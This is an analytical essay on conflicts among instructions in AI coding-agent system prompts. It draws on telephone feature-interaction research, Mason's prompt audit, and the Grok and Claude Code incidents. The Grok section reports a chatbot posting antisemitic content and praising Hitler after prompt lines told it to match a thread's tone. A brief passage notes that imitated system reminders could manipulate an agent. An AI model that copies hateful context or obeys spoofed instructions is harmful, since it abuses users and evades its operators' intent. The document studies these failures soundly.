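Calder and colleagues asked whether a decade of research had solved the problem, and their pessimistic answer was that "the problem is still unresolved and we have failed thus far". Few working systems used run-time methods, and researchers had rarely tried the design processes in practice. Formal methods had brought no clear progress. Most experiments were small and used interactions that the researchers already knew about, although the goal was to find new ones. According to Kolberg and Magill, the methods saw limited use partly because researchers had often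 overlooked business considerations and many methods required detailed knowledge of the services or extremely complex models of them.

Calder and colleagues thought, however, that work on formal methods had greatly improved the understanding of the problem, above all by showing that adding features is non-monotonic, meaning that a new feature can make something false that was true of the system before. Gerard Holzmann and Margaret Smith had used a model checker, a program that searches a model's states for errors, to verify parts of the PathStar switch. Entrants in two contests for detection methods had found unexpected interactions. Because companies were reluctant to discuss their methods, Calder and colleagues could only assume that industry had adopted some of the research.

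The amount of research on each family of methods did not match how promising the family seemed. For every paper on run-time methods, the reviewers counted about two on software engineering and four on formal methods. They speculated that few companies used run-time methods because engineers could handle the interactions they met by practical means during design, and because the necessary changes to the network may have cost too much. The interaction clauses fit this explanation, since they settle conflicts at design time, in ordinary prose.

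### Competing providers and home-made features

Deregulation made interactions harder to handle during design because it required the established telephone companies to open their networks to other firms. A provider could still use most of the existing methods on its own services, but not on combinations with a competitor's. Competitors kept the details of their services private, so outsiders could not model them accurately or write a reliable table of pairs. New services appeared continually, so nobody had a complete list. A provider that found a problem could not edit the other firm's code.

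Two features might therefore run together for the first time during a customer's call. Calder and colleagues concluded that only run-time methods that did not need detailed knowledge of the services could handle interactions between providers. This ruled out managers that relied on tables. It left methods like Marples and Magill's, which were few and hard to build, and perhaps negotiation, if providers could agree on a common interface. Kolberg and Magill's filter is a partial exception, because an outsider can describe what a service does to a connection without seeing its code. The filter can flag a risk, but only between services that somebody knows about, and it cannot resolve a conflict during a call.

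Deregulation also made it unclear who should fix the problem when two firms' services failed to work together. It might be either provider, their suppliers, the network operator or the customer. Calder and colleagues thought this had to be settled before engineers designed new methods, because the answer determines where the software for handling interactions should go. They expected social, commercial and possibly legal forces to settle it.

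Two years later, *On detecting feature interactions in the programmable service environment of Internet telephony* (Nakamura, Leelaprute and colleagues, 2004) described interactions among the classic telephone features as "now fairly well understood". But Internet telephony had created a new problem by letting customers write their own features as short scripts. Most of these customers were not engineers, and their scripts were scattered across the internet, so nobody could list every feature or assign priorities in advance.

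Nakamura and colleagues began with mistakes inside a single script. They defined eight warnings, including one for a script that blocks calls to a number and then, in its "otherwise" branch, sends all other calls to that number. They then combined the scripts of the people on a call and checked the result for the same warnings. If the combination triggered a warning that neither script triggered alone, the features interacted. The method found five interactions among the ready-made features of an open-source telephone system. It is best suited to scripts on one server, or on servers that trust one another.

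*Online Detection of Feature Interactions of CPL Services*, by Wang, Xu and Reiff-Marganiec, applied a similar idea while calls were in progress. Its manager records the connections that a script is meant to make or forbid. If A's screening forbids a connection from A to C and B's forwarding creates one, the manager finds the same connection on both lists and reports an interaction, even though screening never acted because A had dialed B. The method considers at most two features at a time. The paper justifies this limit by noting that researchers had not identified much need to detect interactions among three or more. The limit avoids many checks, since 80 features form 82,160 groups of three.

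Both methods depend on a scripting language in which "reject" and "forward" have fixed meanings, so a program can compare two scripts. Prompt fragments are ordinary prose, so a person or a model has to interpret what each one requires and when it applies before a program can compare them this way.

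## An audit of three coding agents' prompts

Kolberg and Magill's program could compare telephone services because they had first reduced each service to a short formula. In *Arbiter*, Tony Mason (2026), a researcher at the University of British Columbia and the Georgia Institute of Technology, prepared the fragments of Claude Code's prompt in a similar way, by hand. He also had a series of language models read the prompts of three coding agents and note anything that seemed interesting: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI (which runs in a terminal) and Google's equivalent, Gemini CLI. He published the study in March and corrected it in October.

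| Agent | Lines | Characters | Where Mason got the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, version 2.1.50 | 1,490 | 78,000 | The published software package |
| Codex CLI | 298 | 22,000 | A text file in the open-source code |
| Gemini CLI | 245 | 27,000 | A program he wrote to combine the fragments in Google's open-source code |

### Fifty-six fragments and five rules

Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 fragments. He labeled each with the layer of the system it belongs to, its category (such as security or workflow), its scope (the topics or tools it governs), and whether it commands, forbids, advises or informs. Five rules then look for pairs of fragments in which:

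- one requires what the other forbids;
- both govern the same behavior;
- both contain the same text, word for word;
- both could apply at once and nothing indicates which comes first;
- one depends on the other without stating it.

Ordinary code can find repeated text and missing priorities. The checks for overlap and dependency use a language model, and the check for contradictions uses both methods.

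Mason puts the number of possible checks at about 15,680 (56 × 56 × 5), which counts every pair twice and compares each fragment with itself. Without these extra comparisons, there are 1,540 pairs and 7,700 checks. A filter then discards pairs that share no scope or have the wrong combination of labels. For example, a contradiction requires one fragment that commands and one that forbids. After filtering, 100 to 200 checks remain.

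This is the filtering step from the telephone project P509, and it has the same weakness. If the labels are wrong or incomplete, a pair that conflicts never reaches the detailed check. For example, Mason lists a problem between a rule about short replies and the web search tool's instruction on listing sources. The filter keeps that pair only if somebody has noticed that both affect reply length. Kolberg and Magill looked for interactions among the combinations their program discarded, but Mason reports no such check.

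The rule-based phase produced 21 patterns:

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | An order to use the to-do list tool and a ban on using it |
| Scope overlap | 13 | The rule to read a file before editing it, which appears in three places |
| Priority ambiguity | 2 | Advice to run commands in parallel, and a fixed order of steps for committing code |
| Implicit dependency | 2 | Plan mode restricts the file-editing tools, and a general rule forbids editing files through commands |

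Most of these are not conflicts. The three versions of the read-before-editing rule are worded slightly differently but require the same thing. The danger is that someone will later change one and forget the others. The plan mode example leaves the agent no permitted way to edit a file, which may be intentional, since plan mode exists to keep the agent from making changes while it plans. Mason rates 14 of the 21 patterns as minor.

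He says a program could detect 20 of the 21 patterns without a language model, much as a compiler finds errors in code. But the program would need labels that he assigned by hand, and his own check for overlaps, the largest group, used a model. He is also inconsistent about which pattern needs a model. His text names the plan mode problem, but his full list marks a clash between the rule about short replies and the to-do list tool.

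The figure of 20 is therefore his judgment of what a program could do, not the result of running one. The 21 patterns are also the answer key for the rules, so they cannot be used to measure how many problems the rules miss or how many false alarms they raise.

Some static checks, which examine the text without running the agent, need no hand labels. Mason wrote a parser that breaks a prompt into headings, paragraphs and lists, then reports what developers added, removed, reworded or moved between two versions. This would help a reviewer notice that only one of three copies of a rule had changed. Prompt checkers are also starting to appear as ordinary developer tools. In March 2026, the directory devops-actions (2026) listed the Arbiter Prompt Linter, from a developer with a different account name, which checks system prompts for conflicts, redundancy and ambiguity.

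### Ten models reading in turn

Rules find only the kinds of problem they were written to find. In the second phase, Mason gave models a deliberately vague task. The first model read a prompt, noted whatever it found interesting, rated each finding from "curious" to "alarming", and listed what it had not explored. The next model received the same prompt and all the earlier findings, with instructions not to repeat them. Each model also had to recommend whether to send another.

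Ten models read Claude Code's prompt and produced 116 findings. Two models produced 15 on Codex CLI, and three produced 21 on Gemini CLI, for a total of 152. Some findings concerned problems that none of the five rules covered. One was that Claude Code's model trusts system reminders, which an attacker might imitate. In Codex CLI's prompt, the models found a heading with nothing under it and confusion over whether the agent should identify itself as the model or the product.

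For Claude Code, Mason stopped when three models in a row advised against continuing, although those three had still contributed 25 new findings. For the other two agents, he stopped the first time a model advised it. He acknowledges that the shorter series could have missed a jump like the one in the Claude Code series, where the sixth model added only 5 findings and the seventh added 20.

Running the models cost $0.27, not counting one pass by Claude Opus 4.6 that his subscription covered. Human review would add more than twelve hours of work if a developer spent five minutes checking each of the 152 findings.

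Nobody knows how many of the findings are correct, so somebody would have to do that review. The March version named two safeguards against invented findings, and the October version withdrew both. The first was that several models would confirm one another's findings, but their instructions forbade them to repeat earlier ones. The second was human review, but Mason did not record a verdict on each finding as he read and sorted them, so he cannot give a precision figure (the share of findings that are real problems).

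The October version also weakens what Mason had called his most significant methodological result, that different models find different kinds of problems. Kimi K2.5, for instance, focused on wasted resources, and Claude Opus 4.6 on contradictions. But he had told each model to look where the earlier ones had not, so their findings would have differed anyway. Running one model ten times under the same instructions would show how much the choice of model matters. Mason estimates that this would cost less than a dollar but has not done it. The abstract of the corrected version still presents the result as established.

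### "ALWAYS use" and "NEVER use"

Claude Code had a tool called TodoWrite for keeping a to-do list during a task. The general instructions told the model to "ALWAYS use" it and to use it "VERY frequently". The instructions for committing code and for opening a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a shared project) both contained the words "NEVER use TodoWrite". Mason counts this one conflict as four contradictions, because the instruction to use the tool appears twice and the ban appears in two workflows.

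Most people would read the ban on TodoWrite as an exception to the "always" instruction, because the ban appears only in the instructions for two particular jobs. Similarly, a receptionist might have a standing order to sign in every visitor and a fire procedure that forbids stopping to sign anyone in, and the fire procedure is plainly an exception. If "always" has no exceptions, however, the two instructions truly contradict each other, because the model cannot obey both during a commit.

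This matches a cause on Zave's list, in which one feature is an exception to a more general one. In her "quiet time" example, the exchange could not infer that the subscriber wanted an exception. A language model can often infer this, so the same cause will probably do less harm in a prompt.

The exception still has unclear limits. Suppose a user asks the agent to fix three bugs and commit the result. The agent makes a to-do list of four items, ending with the commit. After committing, it should mark that item as done, which requires TodoWrite. It may do so if the ban covers only the steps of the commit, but if the ban covers any request that includes a commit, the agent should never have made the list.

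Mason recommends rewriting the general instruction so that it excludes these workflows. Cursor's developers wrote one of their instructions this way. *Weird system prompt artefacts*, an article by the software company nilenso about odd instructions in coding agents, quotes Cursor's instruction to write detailed code "even if you have been asked to communicate concisely with the user". With this wording, the developers resolved the conflict with a request for brevity in advance.

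How the TodoWrite instructions came to conflict is unknown. Mason infers that different teams wrote them, or that one team wrote them at different times. The nilenso article describes another process that could cause such conflicts. Developers correct unwanted behavior by adding short instructions, which accumulate until nobody remembers the reason for each one.

Mason rates all four contradictions as critical, which he defines as guaranteed to cause incorrect behavior. That seems too severe. If the model treats the ban as an exception, it probably does what both authors intended. If it follows the general order, the user gets an unnecessary to-do list.

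### Preferences that compaction supposedly deleted

Gemini CLI had a tool called `save_memory` for storing a user's lasting preferences. The program's compaction summaries have a fixed set of fields, and Mason reports that none was for saved preferences. The compaction prompt describes the summary as the agent's only memory of the past. He concludes that compaction was certain to delete saved preferences, even though the memory tool and the compaction prompt each worked correctly.

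The conclusion does not follow, because the preferences were also saved in a file, which compaction leaves unchanged when it shortens the conversation. According to Gemini CLI's *Memory Tool (`save_memory`)*, the tool added each preference to a file called GEMINI.md in the user's home directory. Gemini CLI's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files* explains that the harness sends the contents of such files to the model "with every prompt".

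*Gemini CLI context compression*, sam-saffron-jarvis's analysis of the source code from early March 2026, gives more reasons for doubt. According to the analysis, compaction normally summarizes about the first 70% of the conversation and keeps the rest word for word. The summary has a field for constraints and preferences the user has established. The harness then prompts the model to check the summary for omissions and correct it. Mason examined code from February, so the field for preferences may have been added later.

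A preference might still disappear temporarily if the user saved it during the current session. The documentation states only that later sessions will load the file. According to Gemini CLI's *Manage context and memory*, users who edit a GEMINI.md file during a session must reload it before the agent sees the change. If the tool's own additions worked the same way, the agent would see a new preference only in the conversation until the next session, and a poor summary could omit it.

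Even this gap may not exist. Compaction in an interactive session starts a new chat. *Dive into Context Engineering*, an article on Gemini CLI's design, explains that the harness regenerates the system prompt whenever a chat starts. The new prompt would include the preference if the harness also reread the file then.

For outside confirmation, Mason cites a Google bug report about compaction getting stuck in an endless loop. Google's fix did not add a field for saved preferences, which he takes as evidence that the engineers fixed a symptom and missed the cause. But an endless loop is a different fault from lost preferences, and engineers who knew that the preferences were in a file had no reason to add the field.

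If compaction did delete preferences, the closest match among the causes of telephone feature conflicts would be competition for a shared resource. Compaction and the memory feature both use the context window, so compaction would discard text that the memory feature needed, much as the conference feature absorbed keypad tones that a menu needed. Keeping a second copy in a file avoids the problem, as Claude Code does when it reloads the main CLAUDE.md from disk.

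Google has since removed the `save_memory` tool from Gemini CLI, which now stores preferences by editing the memory files directly. Its developers deliberately kept a line in the prompt to tell models that `save_memory` does not exist.

### Explaining every tool call in fewer than three lines

Gemini CLI's prompt required a one-sentence explanation before every tool call. It also called for fewer than three lines of output and banned "mechanical tool-use narration". Mason concludes that no model could obey all three instructions on a task with several tool calls.

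Whether that is true depends on what the limit covers. Suppose a task takes four tool calls. If the limit covers everything the agent writes between two user messages, four explanations on separate lines exceed it. If it covers each piece of text before a tool call, a one-sentence explanation fits easily. The wording matters too, because in some versions of the prompt the limit is a goal to meet whenever practical.

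An agent could also satisfy both the ban on narration and the rule about explanations if it always gave reasons. For example, it could write "The port number is probably in the settings file, so I'll look there" instead of "I will now call the file reader," which only narrates.

This conflict resembles the one between call waiting and call forwarding, which both respond to a busy line. Here, a tool call triggers one rule that requires text and another that discourages it. Treating the more specific rule as an exception worked for TodoWrite, but it does not work here because the rule about explanations and the ban on narration both apply specifically to tool calls. As with the busy line, someone has to specify what should happen, perhaps by exempting explanations from the limit.

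### Text without behavior

Mason studied the text of the prompts and did not run the agents, so the study does not show how often any of these problems changed what an agent did. He points to experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues in which instruction files written by a model lowered success rates and raised costs by 20 to 23%. Those experiments measured the effect of whole files, which could do harm because they are long or unnecessary, even if they contain no contradictions.

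At least one company was checking its system prompts, contrary to his closing remark that "Nobody is checking" them. *feat(core): overhaul system prompt for rigor, integrity, and intent alignment* (NTaylorMullen, 2026) rewrote much of Gemini CLI's prompt and added tests of the agent's behavior. One test checks that the agent leaves the files alone when asked to inspect some code for bugs, and another checks that it fixes the bugs when asked to.

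During the review, a colleague ran the project's existing behavioral tests on the new prompt and found that some no longer seemed to pass in all three runs. Such tests can show that a change disturbed something else, but not which fragments were responsible. Mason's rules do identify a pair of fragments, but they don't show whether the pair affects behavior.

### Three prompts, three architectures

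Mason's broadest claim is that how developers build a prompt determines what goes wrong with it. He calls Claude Code's prompt a monolith, a single large document that grew as developers added to it, with contradictions where its parts meet. He describes Codex CLI's prompt as flat, with few features and few problems. He calls Gemini CLI's prompt modular because code assembles it from separately written fragments, and he places its faults where those fragments join.

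Each category contains only one prompt, so any other difference between the products could explain the results. Claude Code's prompt had five times as many lines as Codex CLI's, ten models read it instead of two, and only it went through the rule-based phase. The October version therefore calls the link between architecture and faults a hypothesis, although its abstract still describes a strong correlation.

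The label "monolith" is also doubtful. The April 2026 reconstruction showed that Claude Code assembles its prompt from always-present and conditional fragments, much as Gemini CLI does. Mason found that the structure of Claude Code's prompt stayed the same across 49 sessions in early March, with only details such as the date and the current folder changing. This is compatible with conditional assembly, since many of the conditions depend on settings and connected tools, and sessions with the same configuration would produce the same prompt. If both prompts are modular, architecture does not explain the difference in their faults.

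The texts also covered different parts of what each model receives. Mason's text for Claude Code included the descriptions of more than 15 tools. His text for Codex CLI was a single file of instructions without the tool definitions, which Codex sends to the model separately. At least 9 of the 13 overlaps in Claude Code's prompt involved a tool description, and the ban on TodoWrite was in the commit rules, which Claude Code keeps in the description of its command tool. If Mason had left out Claude Code's tool descriptions as well, the audit would have missed many of its problems. Codex CLI's prompt may therefore look cleaner partly because he examined less of what the model receives.

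For Gemini CLI, he switched on every optional fragment to get the largest possible prompt. Prompts in real sessions differ. *Gemini CLI Context Management Research*, a March 2026 reading of the source code, lists fragments that depend on whether the agent is in plan mode, whether it runs in a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what it can change) and whether the project uses the version-control program Git.

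The prompt text also depends on the model. NTaylorMullen's rewrite applied only to the Gemini 3 family, and older models still received the previous text. Gemini CLI's developers later removed the memory tool instructions from the prompt for Gemini 3 but kept them for Gemini 2.5.

A prompt with everything switched on can contain conflicts that no user would encounter. It can also hide problems that appear only when a fragment is missing. For example, one fragment may use a term that only another explains, so the term is undefined in sessions without the second fragment.

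Mason also found tensions that do not depend on the three categories. All three prompts told the agent to continue until the task was complete, but also to ask before acting when a request was ambiguous. They named several sources of authority, such as system instructions, configuration files and user messages, without fully specifying which took precedence. They also had modes that changed which rules applied. These tensions probably come from what people want from a coding agent, so reorganizing the text would not remove them.

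### Can a model detect a conflict that it also resolves?

When an agent's instructions contradict each other, it uses judgment to reconcile them. Mason argues that this prevents the agent from noticing the contradictions, so he wants something other than the agent to check its prompt.

Mason's own results are evidence against the strong form of this claim. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models Claude Code uses, was the first to read Claude Code's prompt. It produced 21 findings, the most of any model in the series, although going first gave it an advantage. Mason lists structural contradictions among the model's main concerns. So a model that would have to resolve the prompt's contradictions while working was able to find some of them when he asked it to read the prompt.

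Whether an agent reports a conflict between rules seems to depend more on its task than on which model it is. An agent in the middle of a commit has a job to finish and no instruction to report conflicting rules. It may well resolve the conflict silently, as Mason expects, but he did not test this. A researcher could test it by giving an agent a commit to make, adding an instruction to report any conflicting rules, and counting how often it mentions TodoWrite. In telephone networks, Marples and Magill's feature manager both detected and resolved conflicts between features.

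A better argument for an outside check is that a model that sees the ban on TodoWrite as an obvious exception may not report it, and Mason warns that models with similar training may overlook the same things. A fixed rule that compares every command with every ban on the same tool would still flag the pair. A person could then decide whether the exception is clear enough or needs to be written into the general rule.

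## Two products changed by a few lines: Grok and Claude Code

Mason's audit found conflicting text but could not show how it affected an agent's behavior. In two other cases, the behavior was noticed first. In July 2025, a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, praised Hitler in public. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's customers complained that Claude Code had become worse at programming. By their own accounts, both companies traced at least part of the problem to a few lines of prompt text.

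### Sixteen hours of old instructions

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly when users of the social network X mention @grok in a post. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that on July 8, 2025, the account named itself MechaHitler after a video game character, posted antisemitic stereotypes about a Jewish surname, and recommended Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with "vile anti-white hate". Other users got it to write violent rape narratives.

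xAI published its explanation on July 12. It gives this sequence, in Pacific time:

1. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update changed code upstream of the bot. The change unintentionally appended a set of deprecated instructions, which xAI no longer meant to use, to what the model received.
2. On the morning of July 8, staff noticed the bad replies and began to investigate.
3. At about 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the update, xAI switched the bot off on X.
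4. After finding the cause, xAI deleted the appended instructions. It then tested the bot again, partly on simulations of the threads that had set it off.

Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of Congress in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider that the incident involved no change to the model's parameters or training data. She called it "a bug, plain and simple".

The appended set had eleven lines. Several were harmless, such as an instruction to reply in the language of the post and another to admit when an answer is a guess. xAI blamed three:

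- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that" in its response.
- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating the original post.

According to xAI, these lines led the bot to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances to make its reply engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, the instruction about tone made the bot prioritize matching the earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

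None of the three lines mentions hate speech or cancels a rule against it. Matching the tone of a post is ordinary advice for a bot that answers both jokes and serious questions, and it is compatible with the duty to answer responsibly unless the post is hateful. A's call screening similarly worked until B forwarded a call. The appended set also told Grok to stick to "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality", but it did not rank this above matching the tone of a thread.

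The old lines probably came from an earlier version of the prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that an update two months earlier had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, and one of the eleven lines gives almost the same warning. If they did, the model was receiving instructions from two versions at once, and the people who wrote the new version had no reason to check it against text they thought was gone.

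### Removing one line at a time

To find the lines responsible, xAI used *ablation*, which means removing one piece at a time and measuring what changes. An engineer collects inputs that trigger the bad behavior and runs each several times with the full prompt, because a model can answer the same input differently. The engineer then deletes one line, runs the same inputs again and compares how often the behavior occurs. For eleven lines, this takes twelve versions of the prompt, including the full one, while testing every subset would take 2^11, or 2,048.

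The cheaper test can mislead when lines work together. Suppose that either of two lines is enough to make the bot copy a hateful tone. Deleting one leaves the other in place, the behavior continues, and both lines look innocent. If the behavior needs both lines, deleting either one stops it, and each looks like the sole cause. Adding each line by itself to a clean prompt separates these cases:

| How lines A and B work | Delete one from the full set | Add one to a clean prompt |
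|---|---|---|
| A alone causes the behavior | It stops only without A | It appears only with A |
| Either one is enough | It continues | It appears with either |
| Both are needed | It stops without either | It does not appear |

xAI reports "multiple ablations and experiments" but gives no results for individual lines. Its account therefore identifies three suspects without establishing whether each did damage alone. The two lines about tone and human-like replies ask for similar things, so they could easily have masked each other in a test that removed only one.

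### A line that xAI did not blame

xAI had also changed Grok's published system prompt shortly before the incident. NPR reports that a weekend update told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. xAI removed the first instruction on Tuesday, July 8, the day of the offensive posts, but it is not among the three lines the company later blamed.

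Some observers doubted xAI's account that Grok had copied the people around it, though that account fits Musk's statement, reported by CBS News, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations "easily falsified", according to Ha (2025), in *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’*. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. An instruction to match the tone of a thread cannot explain hateful replies to threads that were not hateful. The line about offending people or the published permission might explain them.

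A later New York Times test shows that changes to the system prompt can shift Grok's answers without a coding accident. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions using system prompts from various dates. One question asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" when given the May 16 prompt. When given the July 6 prompt, which contained the new permission, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions.

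A shift on survey questions is much less extreme than praising Hitler. The timing also favors xAI's account, because the permission was in place before the old lines were added, and the worst posts came after. On July 15, xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, so the company evidently considered the permission acceptable without the old lines. The two could still have done more harm together than either did alone. Replaying the July 8 threads with only the permission, only the old lines, both, and neither would settle the question, but xAI has published no such comparison.

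### What xAI changed

xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the surrounding code, added monitoring and new checks before release, and promised to publish the bot's new system prompt. It says that even before the incident it normally tested the bot's prompt and tools against the range of personas found on X, but it does not explain whether the July 7 update went through these tests. A much simpler check might have been enough, since comparing the finished prompt with the approved one before sending it to the model would have revealed eleven extra lines.

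xAI also kept correcting behavior by adding instructions. A few days after the incident, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, recorded a new line for Grok 4, the model that xAI had just released. For questions about Grok's own identity or preferences, the line told the model to distrust outside sources and avoid searching for the answer. xAI later added ", even when asked". Those three words settle in advance a conflict with a user who asks for a search, much as Cursor's developers did for requests to be concise.

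### A length limit in Claude Code

Anthropic had been investigating complaints about Claude Code since early March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, attributes them to three separate changes, only one of which was in the prompt:

| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to reduce long waits | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
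| A bug in the harness kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| The system prompt limited the length of the model's text | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The length limit lasted four days and began more than a month after the first complaints, so it cannot explain most of them. Willison (2026) concluded that two months of complaints had reflected real problems and that the models had not caused them.

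Anthropic added the limit because a new model, Opus 4.7, wrote much more than its predecessor. The instruction told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, found no loss in its evaluations, and released it with the model on April 16.

During the investigation, staff removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit in its April 20 release. For an agent that used to solve 70 of 100 tasks, a 3% drop means solving 67 or 68. In a large set of evaluations, one might fall by that much by chance. A similar drop in two models makes chance less likely, but Anthropic gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

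The limit was not about code, so this is a case of interference. Anthropic does not explain the mechanism, but it mentions that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes the model better at hard problems. The model may use the text between tool calls to work out its next step, and 25 words leave little room for that. Unlike the limit on final responses, the limit between tool calls had no exception for tasks that needed more detail.

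Anthropic writes that the limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". It does not name the other changes or publish the comparison that would show a combined effect. If S is the evaluation score, removing the limit from the finished prompt measures

S(limit and other changes) − S(other changes only)

A combined effect would appear as a difference between this result and

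S(limit only) − S(neither)

If both came to −3%, the limit would do the same harm with or without the other changes. If the second came to zero, the limit would do harm only in combination with the other changes. Someone who tested the limit on the old prompt would then have been right to approve it, but the test result would no longer hold after a colleague edited a different line.

### Why the earlier tests missed it

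Anthropic's pre-release evaluations were too narrow to show the loss. Many employees were also using a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had, meant for testing new features. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague, general decline, and the complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

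The harness bug was hard to find because two features interacted, a kind of problem familiar to telephone engineers. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers used.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the line-by-line ablations. Changes that might make the model less capable would get a longer trial, more evaluations and a gradual release, and more employees would use the public version. Anthropic also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and added a rule to its own CLAUDE.md that an instruction written for one model must reach only that model. The length limit had been a response to Opus 4.7's habits, but two other models also received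 it.

These checks make an undetected loss less likely but don't rule it out. Three months later, Willison interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team on stage. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Wu says of changes to the system prompt that "we don't have complete confidence". The team starts with evaluations of whether the agent completes its tasks. It is adding tests for habits that annoy users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue.

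### Taking rules out

By July 2026, Anthropic had cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80%, partly because of clashes like the one over comments and documentation. The old prompt told the model to write no comments by default and never more than "one short line". Anthropic says older models often wrote incorrect comments, so it accepted a rule that was sometimes wrong, such as when a user wanted full documentation or very complex code needed a long explanation. The new prompt tells the model to match the "comment density, naming, and idiom" of the surrounding code.

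Wu describes the general problem as instructions that are right about 90% of the time. For example, Claude Code's prompt used to require the agent to verify every change to a user interface, which wastes effort when the user only wants one word replaced. She argues that the wording should be accurate in every case because the model receives the instruction every time. Shihipar adds that prohibitions affect the model especially strongly and become confusing when a skill or a user later asks for the opposite.

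A shorter system prompt leaves fewer pairs of rules that might conflict. Suppose the operator's prompt contains 50 rules and the user's files contain 20, which makes 2,415 pairs. If the operator cuts its share to 10 rules, 435 pairs remain. The remaining conflicts should also be easier to find, since 190 of those pairs lie entirely within the user's own files. With fewer instructions to reconcile, a model can use more of its reasoning for the task. OpenAI also recommends shorter prompts. According to guidance that Willison quotes, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% in a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents and cut the number of tokens by 41 to 66%. OpenAI credits the removal of repetition and examples along with simpler tool descriptions, so the figures do not isolate the benefit of removing conflicts.

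Anthropic measured no loss on its coding evaluations after the cut, but those evaluations could have missed one. Its first evaluations of the length limit also showed no loss, and it found one only after running more. Coding evaluations also mostly measure whether the program works, so an agent could ignore a team's rule about comments in every file and still get full marks.

### Where the decision goes

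One argument against relying on a model's judgment is that written rules are easier to test. Because their problems came from lines in the prompt, xAI and Anthropic could remove a line and see what changed. They couldn't do the same with a model's judgment about comments, which isn't in the prompt. A reviewer can also compare two written rules before release, as Mason's method did with the instructions on TodoWrite. If the model decides each case for itself, the policy exists only in its training and may change with the next model, without any edit that a reviewer could see.

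The new instruction on comments shows how a conflict can become harder to notice. Suppose a team's CLAUDE.md requires a comment on every function, but most of the team's existing code has none. Anyone who read both the old ban and the team's rule could have seen that they conflicted. The new instruction conflicts with the rule only in projects where the existing code has few comments, and Anthropic's reviewers cannot see the team's code.

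An instruction to match the surroundings gives the surroundings some authority over what the model writes. xAI's line about tone and Anthropic's line about code both tell the model to take its standard from whatever is already there. That standard is usually good in a well-kept project, but it was disastrous in a thread full of hate speech. Copying a project's poor commenting habits would probably do little harm, but a developer who replaces a fixed rule with "match what you find" should consider the worst material the model could find.

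Those who favor relying on the model's judgment can reply that the longer prompt did not make the decision visible either. When one instruction called for documentation and another banned comments, the model already had to choose between them without a written rule for doing so. Removing the ban reduced that conflict. This reply seems right for conflicts that nobody had resolved in writing. It does not apply where someone had written down an exception or an order of precedence, because deleting that text discards a decision that people could read and test.

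The better choice therefore depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. A misplaced comment is visible in the finished code and takes seconds to remove, so it is reasonable to leave comments to the model's judgment. Deleting a user's files is more serious, and was one of the worst cases that Anthropic's early, strongly worded rules were meant to prevent. Even if the model now usually handles such cases well without the rule, a permission setting in the harness can block the command when it does not.

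Developers could also test the agent's judgment by running it a hundred times in the project with uncommented code and counting how often it follows the team's rule. That frequency would hold only for the model tested. Anthropic now maintains different system prompts for different models, and its older models still receive the long one. The same CLAUDE.md can therefore conflict with one model's system prompt and fit with another's.

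## Tools, extensions and skills written by different authors

xAI and Anthropic could delete suspicious lines one at a time because each company controlled the prompt it was testing. A programmer who adds a database company's MCP server, a stranger's skill and her team's instruction file to an agent is in a weaker position. The authors of these pieces have probably never read one another's text, and the combination may exist only on her computer, so nobody has tested it. She cannot edit the company's tool descriptions, and the company cannot see her team's file.

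In the Microsoft Research talk *Tool-space Interference*, Easterbrook and Payne contrast agents whose developers control every part with agents to which users can add tools. Microsoft's general-purpose agent Magentic-One has a coordinating agent that assigns work to specialized ones. If it picks the wrong specialist, the developers can add examples to its prompt or rewrite the specialists' tools. MCP lets users add tools after a product ships, and the product's developers cannot make such adjustments for tools they have never seen.

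### Three ways for extensions to collide

Microsoft's *How to diagnose conflicts between AI agent extensions* (2026), by Waldek Mastykarz, uses "extensions" for add-ons such as MCP servers and skills. It describes three kinds of conflict:

- *Overlapping vocabulary.* One tool's description is "manage authentication settings" and another's is "configure identity and access". A developer asks the agent to "set up auth for my app". Both tools fit, so the model picks one, and its choice may change from one run to the next.
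- *Contradictory guidance.* A tool description tells the model always to use version 3 of a software library. The team's instruction file says the team uses version 2 because of its older code.
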